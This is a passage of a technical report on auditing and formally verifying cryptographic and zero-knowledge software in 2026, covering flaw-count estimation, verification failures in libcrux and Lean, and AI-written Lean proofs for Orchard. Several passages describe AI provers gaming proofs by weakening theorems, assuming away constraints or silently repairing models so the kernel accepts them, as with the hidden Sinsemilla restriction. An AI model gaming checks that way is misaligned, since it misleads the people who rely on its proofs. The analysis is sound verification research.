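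*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) shows the value of outside review. AI agents had built a checker for the output of automated solvers, and the project commissioned six independent reviews of part of it. The checker's own validation tool reported full success every time, but four of the six reviews found errors. In one of those four, the reviewer got a false result through the entire process.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

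When two audits of the same code both find flaws, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. For example, they catch some of the frogs in a pond, mark them and let them go, then catch another batch. If half the marked frogs turn up again, the second batch probably contains about half of all the frogs in the pond.

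For audits, let n1 be the number of flaws in the first list, n2 the number in the second and m2 the number in both. The second audit found a share m2/n1 of the first audit's flaws. If it found the same share of all N flaws, then n2/N = m2/n1, which gives

N = n1·n2/m2

Suppose one audit finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 20·15/10 = 30 flaws. The two audits found 25 different flaws between them, so about 5 remain undiscovered.

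Software engineers have used the method on human inspections since Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's list as a capture, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, cites a study that applied it to AI, estimating how complete a language model's security audit was by treating each of several angles of review as a capture. Category Labs points to an online argument by Zooko Wilcox, a founder of Zcash, that uses the frog analogy. The company sees little reason to think that AI has found even most of the bugs in well-tested software, though it takes such estimates "with a grain of salt" because the samples may not be independent.

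The estimate is too low when two auditors tend to notice the same flaws. Suppose the code in the example has 50 flaws, 20 of which neither auditor can see. The auditors can still find 20 and 15 of the other 30, with 10 in common. The estimate is again 30, which leaves out the 20 flaws neither can see. A milder version of the problem arises whenever some flaws are easier to find than others, because both auditors find the easy ones and the large overlap makes the search look nearly complete. The problem is a particular worry with AI auditors that use similar models and instructions.

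Theodoro measured how badly this can go wrong, using logs of AI agents' actions where the true number of actions was known. With three incomplete logs that lost records at random, the method's 95% confidence interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. Theodoro then raised the losses by a fifth for actions that one of the logs could never record. The interval contained the true number only 19% of the time but was hardly wider, so a user would have had no warning.

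Other errors make the estimate too high. If one auditor concentrates on circuits and the other on the verifier, their lists will overlap very little even if both do well. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two auditors seldom make the same one. If each list in the example also contained 5 false findings, with none in common, the formula would give 25·20/10 = 50 instead of 30. Before using the formula, people therefore have to confirm the findings and decide which entries in the two lists describe the same flaw.

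Capture-recapture also can't be used on two clean reports, because both lists are empty and the formula becomes 0·0/0. Even with plenty of minor findings to compare, it is a poor guide to the number of severe flaws, which may be much harder to find. It is most useful as a warning when two competent audits of the same code find many real flaws but few in common, because the code then probably contains more.

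### Orchard after the fix

Soon after the emergency fix in June 2026, Zcash's developers and users had to judge how much a clean report shows. On 8 June, zkSecurity began a review of the corrected Orchard code and the halo2 toolkit for the Tachyon Foundation. Two consultants had one week for the work. They concentrated on the circuit's soundness, but also reviewed the verifier, the components the circuit depends on, and the surrounding code that handles transactions and keys.

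They found nothing that affected the security of the deployed protocol. The firm says it prioritized the riskiest areas because it had too little time to cover everything evenly. It warns that a lack of findings in any area "should not be read as a guarantee that it is free of issues".

At the client's request, the report also excludes halo2 components that Orchard doesn't use, including one for SHA-256, a standard hash function. zkSecurity says this component is known to have serious soundness flaws. Someone who took the report as clearance for all of halo2 could therefore use a component that its reviewers knew to be unsafe.

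A review with Anthropic's Claude Mythos also reportedly found nothing serious after the fix. The two results are encouraging, but how much they lower the risk depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose there was a 20% chance that another serious flaw remained, and that each review had a 50% chance of catching it. One clean review would lower the risk to about 11%. A second would lower it to about 6% if its misses were independent of the first's, or leave it at 11% if both reviews missed the same flaws. Some overlap is likely, since zkSecurity's consultants also used an AI auditor.

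The flaw Hornby found should also affect the starting estimate. Anyone who had relied on the earlier audits that missed it should have become less confident that no other flaws remained. But the new reviewers knew what kind of mistake had got through, and zkSecurity's machine-checked proof of a model of the circuit doesn't depend on anyone's recall in the same way.

Capture-recapture adds little here because neither review found a serious flaw. Someone could compare zkSecurity's lesser findings with the 13 issues Least Authority had confirmed in Orchard and halo2 shortly before, but that would mainly help estimate how many lesser issues remain.

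zkao flagged two of the lesser findings. One was in a hashing component that doesn't fully constrain its result when the input is empty. The other was in a multiplication component that doesn't ensure that two calculations use the same secret number, even if the developer passes the same one to both. Neither affects Orchard, which never hashes an empty input this way and doesn't need the two numbers to match. But if another project used either component differently, or Orchard's developers later changed how they use it, the circuit could become unsound while ordinary tests continued to pass.

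### Code that changes after a clean report

A clean report can also go out of date, as zkSecurity's did when StarkWare refactored stwo-cairo. Small risks add up over many releases. Suppose two independent clean audits have reduced the chance of a serious flaw to 4%, and each new release has a 1% chance of introducing another. After 20 releases without a further audit, the chance that the code contains a serious flaw rises to about 21%. If an AI auditor with a recall of 80% checks every release, and the developers fix what it finds before shipping, it rises to about 8% instead.

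This is the main argument for continuous auditing, which also shortens the time a new flaw stays exploitable. According to Sun, Axiom runs its auditor continuously on OpenVM, alongside human review and formal verification.

Chaliasos goes further and argues that a three-year-old audit is now "almost worthless" in most cases, even if the code hasn't changed. Taken literally, this is too strong, because unchanged code still doesn't contain the mistakes that a competent auditor ruled out. But attackers can now more easily find the mistakes that the auditor missed. A project with an obscure flaw may have been reasonably safe when only a few specialists could have found it, and be in serious danger now that many people can search for it with a language model.

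Projects also have good reason to rescan unchanged code when a better model comes out. In Category Labs' trials, Opus 4.6 missed the reserve-setting flaw on a plain review in March, and Opus 4.8 found it in June. The Orchard flaw followed the same pattern. Attackers can run the new models too, and they may find a flaw first if a project waits for its next scheduled audit.

Continuous auditing also produces false alarms, and someone has to check each one. In the hardware experiment, 3 of 24 reviews of clean code raised a false alarm. At that rate, a daily scan would produce about 45 a year. The number should fall if the auditor keeps a record of findings that people have already rejected, and zkSecurity says that zkao learns from its users' decisions in this way. But the auditor may also learn to suppress warnings about an issue that was harmless in one version of the code and becomes serious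 in the next.

Chaliasos and Pham say zkao aims to keep an AI looking at the code "until no bugs remain that other AI tools can find". That is a reasonable goal for a project whose most likely attackers use the same tools, but it offers less protection against an expert attacker who notices something the tools don't, as Hornby might have been with worse intentions. Chaliasos recommends that whenever anyone finds a flaw without the AI auditor, developers update the auditor to recognise that class of flaw and search the rest of the code for it. He says zkSecurity's own AI auditors have missed flaws that the firm found later.

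## How formally verified code still fails

A formal proof can support claims that a clean audit can't, because it doesn't depend on how hard anyone searched for flaws. But it covers only the code inside the verification boundary, and even there it relies on several things that are assumed to be correct. In 2026, people and AI systems found flaws both in unverified code and in the things the proofs relied on.

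### From specification to running code

Producing a verified program usually takes four steps. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code should do. They then model the code in a proof tool's language, because most tools can't work on the original source directly. They write a proof that the model meets the specification, and a proof checker confirms it. A compiler then turns the original source, not the model, into the program people run, usually together with code that nobody has verified.

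The toy range check, which should accept only numbers below 4, shows how each part can fail:

| What goes wrong | In the toy range check |
|---|---|
| Wrong specification | The specification gives the limit as 8, so a circuit that accepts 7 meets it |
| Model unlike the code | The model has the constraint on b1, but the deployed circuit doesn't |
| Unproved axiom | The proof assumes that b1 is 0 or 1 instead of deriving it from the constraints |
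| Unverified wrapper | The circuit is right, but the application gives it the wrong x |
| Faulty proof checker | The checker accepts a proof with an invalid step |

In all five cases the proof checker reports success. A faulty wrapper makes the running program behave incorrectly. The other faults may do no immediate harm, because code can be correct even when its proof doesn't show it, but they remove the reason to trust the code.

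An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Most projects need a few, for instance to describe what a processor's instructions do. A false axiom can do more damage than a missing proof because it can introduce a contradiction, which would let someone prove any statement about the code.

### Flaws outside libcrux's proofs

The most detailed public record of such failures concerns two libraries from Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptographic software. The first, libcrux, implements the post-quantum standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. The second, hpke-rs, encrypts messages to a recipient's public key. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen flaws in the two libraries, eleven of them new. Nine of the thirteen were in unverified code and four were in specifications and proofs.

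One of the nine came to light in November 2025, when the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same seed on two kinds of ARM computer. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) traces this to fallback code that passed the wrong arguments. Libcrux ran that code on chips without a processor instruction it uses for hashing. Another of the nine, a byte-order mistake, caused decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum encryption.

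The nine differ widely in severity. In hpke-rs, a 32-bit message counter could return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and reuse a number that must never repeat, which can expose the messages. In libcrux, a wrapper set five bits of a random seed to fixed values before hashing it, whereas the standard sets them after hashing. That reduced the seed from 256 random bits to 251, which is still far too many to guess.

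Two more flaws were in the code that decides whether an ML-DSA signature is valid. The standard requires the verifier to reject a signature if certain numbers in it are too large. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, the limit is 130,994. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* explains that the developers doubled one term, which made the limit 262,066. The signature format can't represent a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject a signature. Honest signers stay within the true limit, so ordinary tests would have passed, much as they do on an under-constrained circuit. A dishonest signer could have made signatures that libcrux accepted and other software rejected. Cryspen fixed both flaws in March 2026.

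Cryspen's build listed 27 ML-DSA modules as verified, covering arithmetic, encoding and similar components, but it accepted the top-level signing and verification code without proof. The verification code decides whether a signature is valid, which is the decision users care about most.

### Wrong specifications and unchecked proofs

The other four flaws concern the material meant to provide the guarantee. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes three of them, all in ML-KEM.

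One error was a wrong rounding constant in the specification of ML-KEM's decompression. ML-KEM compresses numbers by scaling them down and rounding, and decompresses them by scaling them back up and rounding again. To round a division by N to the nearest whole number, a program adds N/2, rounded down, before dividing and then discards the remainder. Compression divides by 3,329, so it adds 1,664. Decompression divides by 2^d, so it should add half of 2^d, but the specification also added 1,664 here. When d is 1, zero should decompress to zero, but the specification gave 1,664/2 = 832. Symbolic Software writes that the specification and the standard disagree on every input for all five values of d that it lists. In fact, they agree on about two-thirds of inputs at d = 11, though any disagreement makes the specification wrong.

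The specification also added two polynomials that were in different mathematical forms, without first converting one of them. The third error was in a lemma, an intermediate step in a proof, which stated that numbers of up to 12 bits fit in one bit. A developer had apparently copied the lemma from the one-bit case without changing the limit.

The Rust code was correct in all three places, so it contradicted the specification, and the proofs connecting the two would have failed if anyone had run them. But the build skipped them. F*, the proof language Cryspen uses, lets developers "admit" a module, which means accepting its claims unchecked. By default, Cryspen's build admitted modules marked as slow, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that changed the setting. Cryspen's documentation still listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified.

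The fourth flaw was in the definition of a multiplication that the ML-DSA proofs use to describe processor instructions. It multiplied x by x instead of x by y. The developers had hidden this definition from the automated solver, which used axioms for ordinary multiplication instead. Symbolic Software concludes that all proofs built on these axioms are unsound, which is strictly correct because the axioms contradict the definition. But while the definition stays hidden, the solver works from a correct description of the processor's behavior, so its conclusions about the code may well be right.

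A simple test would have exposed the mistake, because the definition gives 9 for 3 times 5. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), which reports the verification of Rust code in Microsoft's SymCrypt library, describes tests of this kind, in which the researchers ran both their models of processor instructions and the real instructions and compared the results.

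### Cryspen's position and the reply

Cryspen responded on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), a week after the first group of flaws became public and before the errors in the specifications did. Bhargavan, the company's chief research scientist, argues that bugs cluster in unverified parts such as wrappers and platform-specific code, while large verified components have stayed free of them. He had introduced the faulty fallback that Valsorda noticed, in code that never ran on his test machines.

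Bhargavan's main evidence is HACL*, an older verified library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. Its developers generated about 135,000 lines of code from verified F* and added 1,800 lines of unverified C. From 2017 to 2026, they twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, for example on platforms where the developers hadn't tested it. Bhargavan gives no exact count, but if he is right, most of the known bugs came from an unverified part about 1% the size of the rest.

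HACL*'s two specification errors were worse than libcrux's in that the code also had to change, presumably because the proofs had tied it to the wrong specification. Libcrux's code was correct, and skipping the proofs hid the specification error but kept it from spreading to the code.

Bhargavan wrote of libcrux that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software replied with the three errors in ML-KEM. Whether they refute the statement depends on what counts as a bug and what counts as verified code. None of the four errors made the running program compute a wrong answer, so the statement holds if only wrong outputs count as bugs. But Bhargavan counts specification errors among HACL*'s bugs, and by that standard libcrux had bugs too. A module with admitted proofs also shouldn't count as verified.

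The two sides disagree more directly about how often the proofs run. Bhargavan writes that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. Symbolic Software's account of the build suggests that such a run could pass without checking the slow modules. The build files are public, so anyone can check this without relying on either company.

Both companies have something to gain. Cryspen sells verified software, and Symbolic Software, Kobeissi's firm, sells audits and has since released a competitor to hpke-rs. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and then merged the same changes under a Cryspen employee's name. Bhargavan asks reviewers to work constructively with Cryspen and says the company has begun to document more precisely what it has proved.

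Kobeissi sorts the thirteen flaws into five types of boundary failure and compares libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. The same types occurred in both projects, but the projects differed in how well they documented their boundaries, ran their proofs automatically and told users what the proofs covered. This comparison is probably more useful than the number of flaws, because it suggests that such failures are normal and that developers can limit them.

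Kobeissi's *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026) examines hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into an F* model. Nobody has verified the translation, which takes 35 steps. In one mismatch, a number that grows too large stops the program in the model but silently wraps around in the version users normally run. The F* library also named the operation that rotates a number's bits without defining what it does, so a proof couldn't distinguish a cipher that rotates by the right amount from one that doesn't. Kobeissi wrote test programs to expose these gaps, so they don't show that Cryspen's own code contains such errors. Kobeissi also grants that hax provides real guarantees for simple loops and arithmetic.

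It isn't known whether anyone used AI to find the libcrux flaws. Symbolic Software attributes the ML-KEM errors to "one fork and a careful read" and doesn't mention AI in its accounts of the flaws. Many auditors routinely use language models, so that omission doesn't establish that people did the work unaided.

### Fuzzing a verified compression library

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a clearer AI-assisted case. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. That theorem alone would also hold for two functions that left the data unchanged, and it doesn't cover files made by other software, including malicious files. Further proofs cover the compression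 method itself.

In the post's test, a Claude agent looked for flaws after the theorems and documentation had been removed, so that it wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs, they found no memory error in the verified code, but the search found two bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in the code that reads archive files, which nobody had written any theorems about. The code tried to reserve as much memory as a file said it needed, without checking the number, so a tiny file could crash the program. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. When a program requested an enormous array, the size calculation wrapped around to a small number, and the program could then write past the end of the memory it received. The Lean developers had a fix under review when the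 author updated the post.

The result supports Bhargavan's view, though 105 million runs are weaker evidence for the proofs than they sound. The fuzzers were looking for crashes and memory errors, most of which Lean prevents even in ordinary programs without proofs. A wrong output that caused no crash could have gone unnoticed. The post also cites a more demanding experiment from 2011, in which Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found no bugs in the verified stages of the CompCert compiler, but did find some in its unverified front end.

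### Flaws in Lean's own checking

In Lean, the program that finally accepts or rejects a proof is called the kernel. A soundness bug in the kernel lets someone prove False, a statement that is never true and from which everything else follows. (This is a different use of "soundness" from the one for zero-knowledge proofs, though both are about accepting something false.) Between July and September 2026, Lean's developers fixed several such bugs, and AI had helped to find at least five of the flaws:

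| Fix | What was wrong | How people found it | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A check on variables in some definitions was missing | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The recommended tool for untrusted proofs was unaffected |
| 28 July | Some parameters of nested types escaped checking | Ramana Kumar, in an AI-assisted false proof | The recommended tool was fooled, but the independent checker nanoda was not |
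| 14 September | An answer could depend on which questions came before | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | nanoda caught it |
| 14 September | The kernel let through a term it should have rejected | Selsam, with internal models | nanoda was fooled too |
| 14 September | A counter in the runtime could overflow | Selsam, with internal models | Checkers not built on Lean's runtime were unaffected |

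In the Lean Language Reference's release notes, the July bugs appear in *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), and the September bugs in *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). The August notes, *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list fixes for other soundness bugs without naming who found them. One of those bugs also affected comparator, the recommended tool.

According to the Lean team's postmortem, as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug surfaced after Kumar published what looked like a complete disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix within an hour.

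According to the September notes, those three flaws need deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for developers checking their own work. The first July bug was even narrower because it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. These flaws don't suggest that ordinary Lean proofs are wrong, but they do matter for AI-written proofs that nobody has read closely.

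An independent checker reduces the risk, but like a second auditor, it can miss the same error as the first. One of the September flaws was in both Lean and nanoda. Lean's developers also warn that someone could have built a single proof that exploited both Kumar's bug in Lean and an unrelated nanoda bug that had been fixed only shortly before. Another option is to verify the checker itself. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* reports that work on a Lean checker written in Lean has exposed one soundness bug, which has since been fixed.

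A false proof can also look valid when the kernel isn't at fault. Using GPT-5.6, the security firm Trail of Bits found a mismatch in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. Given an extremely large starting position, the function's logical definition returned nothing, but its compiled version returned the entire text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows how this contradiction produced a tiny "proof" of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, with Lean's blue check marks beside it. A user who asked Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen an extra one, which amounts to trusting the compiler. The Lean team fully fixed the problem within five days.

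Even that list doesn't catch everything. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an example in which someone redefines the plus sign as multiplication. Lean then accepts and displays the theorem 1 + 0 = 0, and the standard checks pass, because the theorem is true under the new definition. The reader has to notice that the symbols no longer have their usual meaning.

### Human and AI finds compared

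These finds fall into a pattern when grouped by where the flaw was:

| Where the flaw was | No AI mentioned | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Code outside the proofs | Nine in libcrux and hpke-rs; HACL*'s C code | lean-zip's archive reader |
| Specifications and proofs | Four in libcrux; two in HACL* | None |
| Tools the proofs rely on | Gaps in hax; a bug found through Lean4Lean | Lean's kernel, runtime and compiled code |
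| Running code that violated a theorem with a complete, checked proof | None | None |

The bottom row is the best evidence here for formal verification. HACL*'s specification errors don't belong in it, because that code did what its theorems required. The row would be stronger evidence if we knew how many people had looked for failures that belong in it.

AI did especially well at finding bugs in the verification tools, probably because a program can detect that a proof checker has accepted a proof of False as easily as it can detect a crash. To find a wrong specification, someone has to compare it with the published standard.

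The gap in the AI column may only reflect what people asked the AI to do. The agent that tested lean-zip couldn't have found a wrong specification, because it was given the code with all the specifications removed. An AI auditor might be good at finding wrong specifications, given how well language models did in Anthropic's study when they could compare code with a stated rule. ML-KEM's rounding constant would be a reasonable test case, although newer models' training data may include discussions of it.

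Anyone auditing verified software, human or AI, should start by finding out what its proofs cover. Some developers make this easy. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* describes a label in SymCrypt's source code that marks what the proofs cover, and the interface to programs written in C is explicitly excluded. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) states that its AI-written proofs cover a library's portable code but not the faster versions for particular processors. In libcrux, however, the documentation, code comments and build settings were inconsistent about what the proofs covered in the same module.

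### What is proved for zkVMs

No zkVM had been verified end to end when Kolozyan and colleagues surveyed the field in July 2026. The existing proofs mostly show that a zkVM's constraints match a formal description of the RISC-V instruction set, usually in Lean.

| Component | Does soundness depend on it? | What researchers had proved |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints for ordinary instructions | Yes | Soundness for many zkVMs, completeness for few |
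| Special circuits for costly operations such as hashing | Yes | A few individual circuits |
| Lookup arguments and memory checks | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Underlying proof system | Yes | Work under way on building blocks, not connected to production code |
| Verifier | Yes | One blockchain contract matches its specification |
| Witness generator | No, only completeness | Early research prototypes |

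The verifier result for ZKsync Era, a network that settles transactions on Ethereum, shows only that the verifier meets its specification. Nobody has proved that a verifier meeting that specification rejects false proofs.

The gap in verifying the witness generator is the least worrying. A faulty generator could halt a blockchain by leaving honest users unable to make proofs, but it wouldn't help a forger. The gaps in lookups and verifiers matter more. For example, OpenVM's formal proofs assume that the lookup argument connecting its tables is sound, and the stwo-cairo flaw broke an assumption of this kind.

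Proofs about constraints could have caught some of the other flaws described earlier. RISC Zero's wrong remainder is a clear case, since the constraints allowed a result that the instruction set forbids. An attempt at a comparable proof for Orchard's circuit would have failed at the missing link between the two points, revealing the flaw. Such proofs would have missed the flaw in OpenVM's pairing library, because it was outside the zkVM's own constraints. Linea's Fiat–Shamir mistake was in the verifier, about which researchers have proved very little.

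The model of the circuit also needs checking. Some teams extract the constraints automatically from the zkVM's source code, which keeps the model close to what runs but makes the extraction tool part of the trusted computing base. Others write the model by hand and test it. For the Jolt zkVM, researchers compared their hand-written tables with the real ones on every input where that was feasible, up to 65,536 entries, and on random inputs for the rest. A third approach is to write the circuit inside the proof tool from the start, which avoids a separate model but requires rewriting existing circuits.

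The special circuits for hashing and similar operations deserve more attention. Developers add them because proving such operations one instruction at a time would be far too slow, and a single zkVM may include several. When the firm Nethermind tried to verify one for the Scroll network, it found a critical bug. Some zkVMs can now generate these circuits automatically for the code that runs most often, so people can't verify them all individually. Kolozyan and colleagues suggest verifying the generator's translation instead.

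Even a finished proof may soon be out of date. Some zkVMs have several major releases a year, while outside contractors often do the verification, and several published proofs cover code that is now deprecated. RISC Zero has dealt with part of this problem by running an automated tool, Picus, during development. But Picus looks for nondeterminism, so it misses the same kinds of bugs as the Circom tools that look for nondeterminism.

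## Proofs written with AI in place of an auditor's opinion

Few projects have paid for machine-checked proofs, because specialists had to write them, which was slow and expensive. AI is lowering that cost. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) reports that formal methods are becoming more common in audits as AI tools get better at the work. An auditor can now deliver a theorem about the code as well as a list of suspected flaws.

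### Checking a proof without trusting its author

Lean's kernel checks a proof one step at a time. A language model trying to prove that the toy range check accepts only 0, 1, 2 and 3 may misunderstand the circuit and fail a thousand times. If the kernel accepts the next attempt, the theorem is proved, regardless of the earlier failures or who wrote the proof. Zero-knowledge proofs work the same way, in that users trust only the verifier, which is much smaller than the prover.

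An accepted proof of this kind covers every possible witness, whereas a clean AI audit report is only as good as the auditor's recall. The kernel also rejects bad proofs automatically, so people don't have to check proofs one by one as they do an auditor's candidate findings. The kernel has had soundness flaws, though independent checkers caught several of them.

People still have to check the specification and whether the Lean model matches the running code, because Lean's kernel checks neither. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives an example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). An AI rewrites a library that encrypts internet traffic. The new code passes every test, but one of its branches depends on the secret key, so an attacker could learn about the key by timing the program. Trying to prove that the timing never depends on the key would expose the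 branch, but a proof that the library encrypts and decrypts correctly would succeed despite the leak.

The danger is greater when the AI that writes the proof also writes the theorem or the model. An AI told to prove the broken range check correct could assume that b1 is 0 or 1, or add the missing constraint to its model of the circuit. The kernel would accept either proof, when the attempt should have failed and revealed the flaw.

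### The Orchard circuit in Lean

zkSecurity's review of Orchard in June 2026 shows how this works on a deployed system. A substantial part of the work went into a Lean proof about the entire Action circuit, which enforces the rules for spending and creating notes. zkSecurity calls the proof the most significant outcome of the audit.

The firm used its own framework, Clean, which Mitscha-Baude (2026) describes as a language for writing circuits inside Lean. Each circuit in Clean comes with assumptions about its inputs, a specification, and proofs that the circuit is sound and complete. When a larger circuit uses a smaller one, whoever writes the larger circuit has to prove that the smaller one's assumptions hold there. They can then use the smaller circuit's specification in the larger circuit's proof without examining the smaller circuit's constraints again.

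For Orchard, the result was a proof of soundness and completeness for the whole Action circuit, including every component it uses. Contradictory constraints are trivially sound because no witness satisfies them, so a mistake in the model could make a soundness theorem true but worthless. The completeness proof rules this out by showing that honest witnesses satisfy the constraints.

The proof contains no "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing step, and depends on one axiom. The axiom gives the number of points on Pallas, the elliptic curve Orchard uses. zkSecurity calls the axiom benign, which seems fair because anyone can check the number with standard software, and it doesn't depend on how Orchard's developers wrote the circuit.

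zkSecurity states two limits. The first is that nothing mechanically connects the Lean circuits to Orchard's Rust code. Clean represents a circuit as plain equations over a single sequence of witness values. Halo2 arranges the values in rows and columns, and developers switch each equation on for particular rows. Because the two don't correspond exactly, the firm settled for an approximate translation. Language models helped to write it, with strong instructions to follow the source but no mechanism to enforce them. zkSecurity acknowledges that it could accidentally have verified different circuits from the ones Orchard uses.

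This limit matters for the kind of flaw Hornby found, a value that the code wrote but never constrained. A translator who knew what the loop was supposed to do could easily have written the constraint into the Lean version without noticing that the Rust lacked it. Halo2's row switches create a similar risk. If a loop stops one row early, the values in the last row are unconstrained, and the Lean proof will expose the mistake only if the translator reproduces it.

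The second limit is that people neither wrote nor reviewed some of the specifications. zkSecurity's staff reviewed and co-wrote the one for the top-level circuit, and have "reasonable confidence" in it. The unreviewed ones for smaller components matter less for Orchard than they might seem to. If a component's specification is too weak, the proof of the circuit that uses it will fail, and if it states more than the constraints enforce, the component's own proof will fail. But other projects also use these components, sometimes in ways that Orchard doesn't, and an unreviewed specification can seriously mislead their developers.

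### The hash of an empty message

One of the components computes Sinsemilla, a hash function that starts at a fixed point Q on the curve and moves to a new point for each piece of the message. An empty message has no pieces, so its hash should be Q. In that case, halo2's circuit constrains the result's x-coordinate to match Q's, but not its y-coordinate. zkSecurity showed that the circuit would accept −Q, which has the same x-coordinate as Q but the opposite y-coordinate.

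A theorem that the circuit is sound for messages of every length is therefore false. According to zkSecurity, the flaw blocked the required soundness proof, and the language models' version of the circuit works around it by requiring a message of length n + 1. Since n is a non-negative integer, the message always has at least one piece. With that restriction the theorem is true, and the kernel accepted the proof.

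The theorem about Orchard is unaffected, because the Action circuit never hashes an empty message. But anyone who concluded from the proof that halo2's hash component is sound would be wrong, because the Rust function accepts empty messages, which the Lean version can't express. The only sign of the problem in the Lean code is the "+ 1" in the message's length, which a reviewer could easily mistake for a routine detail.

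An auditor would have wanted to know why the proof was stuck. The AI-written proof hid a real flaw, a missing constraint that the AI auditor zkao flagged during the engagement. The two methods were useful together because zkao examined the Rust code itself, including inputs that the Lean version had excluded.

zkSecurity nevertheless believes that its process would have exposed any soundness gap in the complete Action circuit "with very high probability". The formula for clean audits shows how much depends on that estimate. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the corrected circuit still had a serious flaw. If a flawed circuit had a 5% chance of getting a completed proof anyway, through a bad translation or specification, the finished proof would lower the risk to about 1.2%. If that chance were 50%, the risk would fall only to 11%, the same as after a clean review by an auditor with a recall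 of 50%. The firm's estimate is an informed opinion from people who know the code well, but it has published no measurement to support it. One could get a measurement by removing constraints from the Rust code and counting how often the process still produced a finished proof.

Even if the Lean and Rust circuits matched perfectly, proofs about the circuit wouldn't cover the rest of Orchard. zkSecurity's manual review also found that Orchard's library gives wallets no ready-made way to check that an encrypted note matches the payment the user is approving. A user could approve a payment that looks correct but that the recipient couldn't detect or spend. No theorem about the circuit would reveal this, because the network doesn't require the encrypted note to be readable.

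### Connecting the proof to the Rust code

In its July report, zkSecurity said it was working with the Tachyon Foundation to remove both limits. The new version is meant to include a mechanical check that the Lean circuits match halo2's constraints, and a careful review of the specifications at every level. As of early December 2026, the firm does not appear to have announced that the new version is finished.

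Ironwood, the pool that replaced Orchard, launched in July with its own formal verification. ZODL says the verification rules out design errors that could allow undetectable counterfeiting, provided the protocol's cryptographic assumptions hold. It covers the design "rather than every line of code implementing it", so Ironwood also went through independent audits. zkSecurity lists a 4 September report titled *Adversarial Testing of the Ironwood Formal Verification*, and its news page describes an audit write-up on the subject as covering "where Lean proofs meet Rust", which is also where the Orchard proof is weakest.

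Proofs can be linked mechanically to circuit code. Nethermind's *Formal Verification of Halo2 Circuits in Lean* (2025) describes Halva, a tool that exports constraints from halo2's own circuit-generation process to Lean. According to Kolozyan and colleagues, the developers of SP1, another zkVM, have extracted constraints automatically and expressed them in Clean. Axiom extracts OpenVM's circuits from the production Rust code and has AI agents write the proofs.

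*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a similar division of work for ordinary cryptographic code. One set of tools translates production Rust into Lean, a shared library provides the mathematical specifications, and two commercial AI systems, Aristotle and Aleph, write the proofs.

If an extraction tool translates the Rust circuit into Lean, the AI writing the proof can't repair the circuit unnoticed during translation. If the Rust lacks a constraint, the Lean version will lack it too, and the proof will get stuck there. The AI might still try to weaken the theorem, so people also have to control the specification. Axiom treats both the extraction and the specification as needing human review, and it has checks to stop agents from gaming the theorem.

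Extraction adds a tool to the trusted computing base. It also reduces a well-organised circuit to a flat list of equations, which, as Kolozyan and colleagues point out, makes proofs longer and harder to reuse. That is less of a problem if an AI writes the proofs. Tools that translate general Rust handle only part of the language, which is a harder limit to overcome. They treat some of the fastest code, such as inline assembly, as a black box, and cryptographic libraries use a lot of it.

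In a discussion of *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, one commenter argues that if developers write a program in Lean from the start, the proof and the running program can diverge only in the compiler. Another commenter expects most AI-assisted programming to stay in Python and TypeScript. Kolozyan and colleagues note that the code defining a circuit's constraints doesn't have to run fast, which makes circuits better candidates for Lean than most software.

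### Trail of Bits' review of Miden

Trail of Bits used AI agents more broadly in its review of the Miden zkVM, which Dahlgren described in September 2026. Miden's developers approached the firm in late 2025, before the code was complete, so its staff had six months to prepare. Part of the review covered Miden's core library, a small set of cryptographic routines written in a new assembly language with almost no developer tools.

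The language is hard to read because instructions take their inputs from a stack of values and put their results back on top. The code doesn't name these values, so a reviewer has to work out what is on the stack at each point. Most routines don't declare how many inputs they take or results they leave, and a mistake about one routine's counts can spoil the analysis of every routine that calls it.

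The firm's agents built four main tools:

- an editor extension that explains instructions and shows how they change the stack
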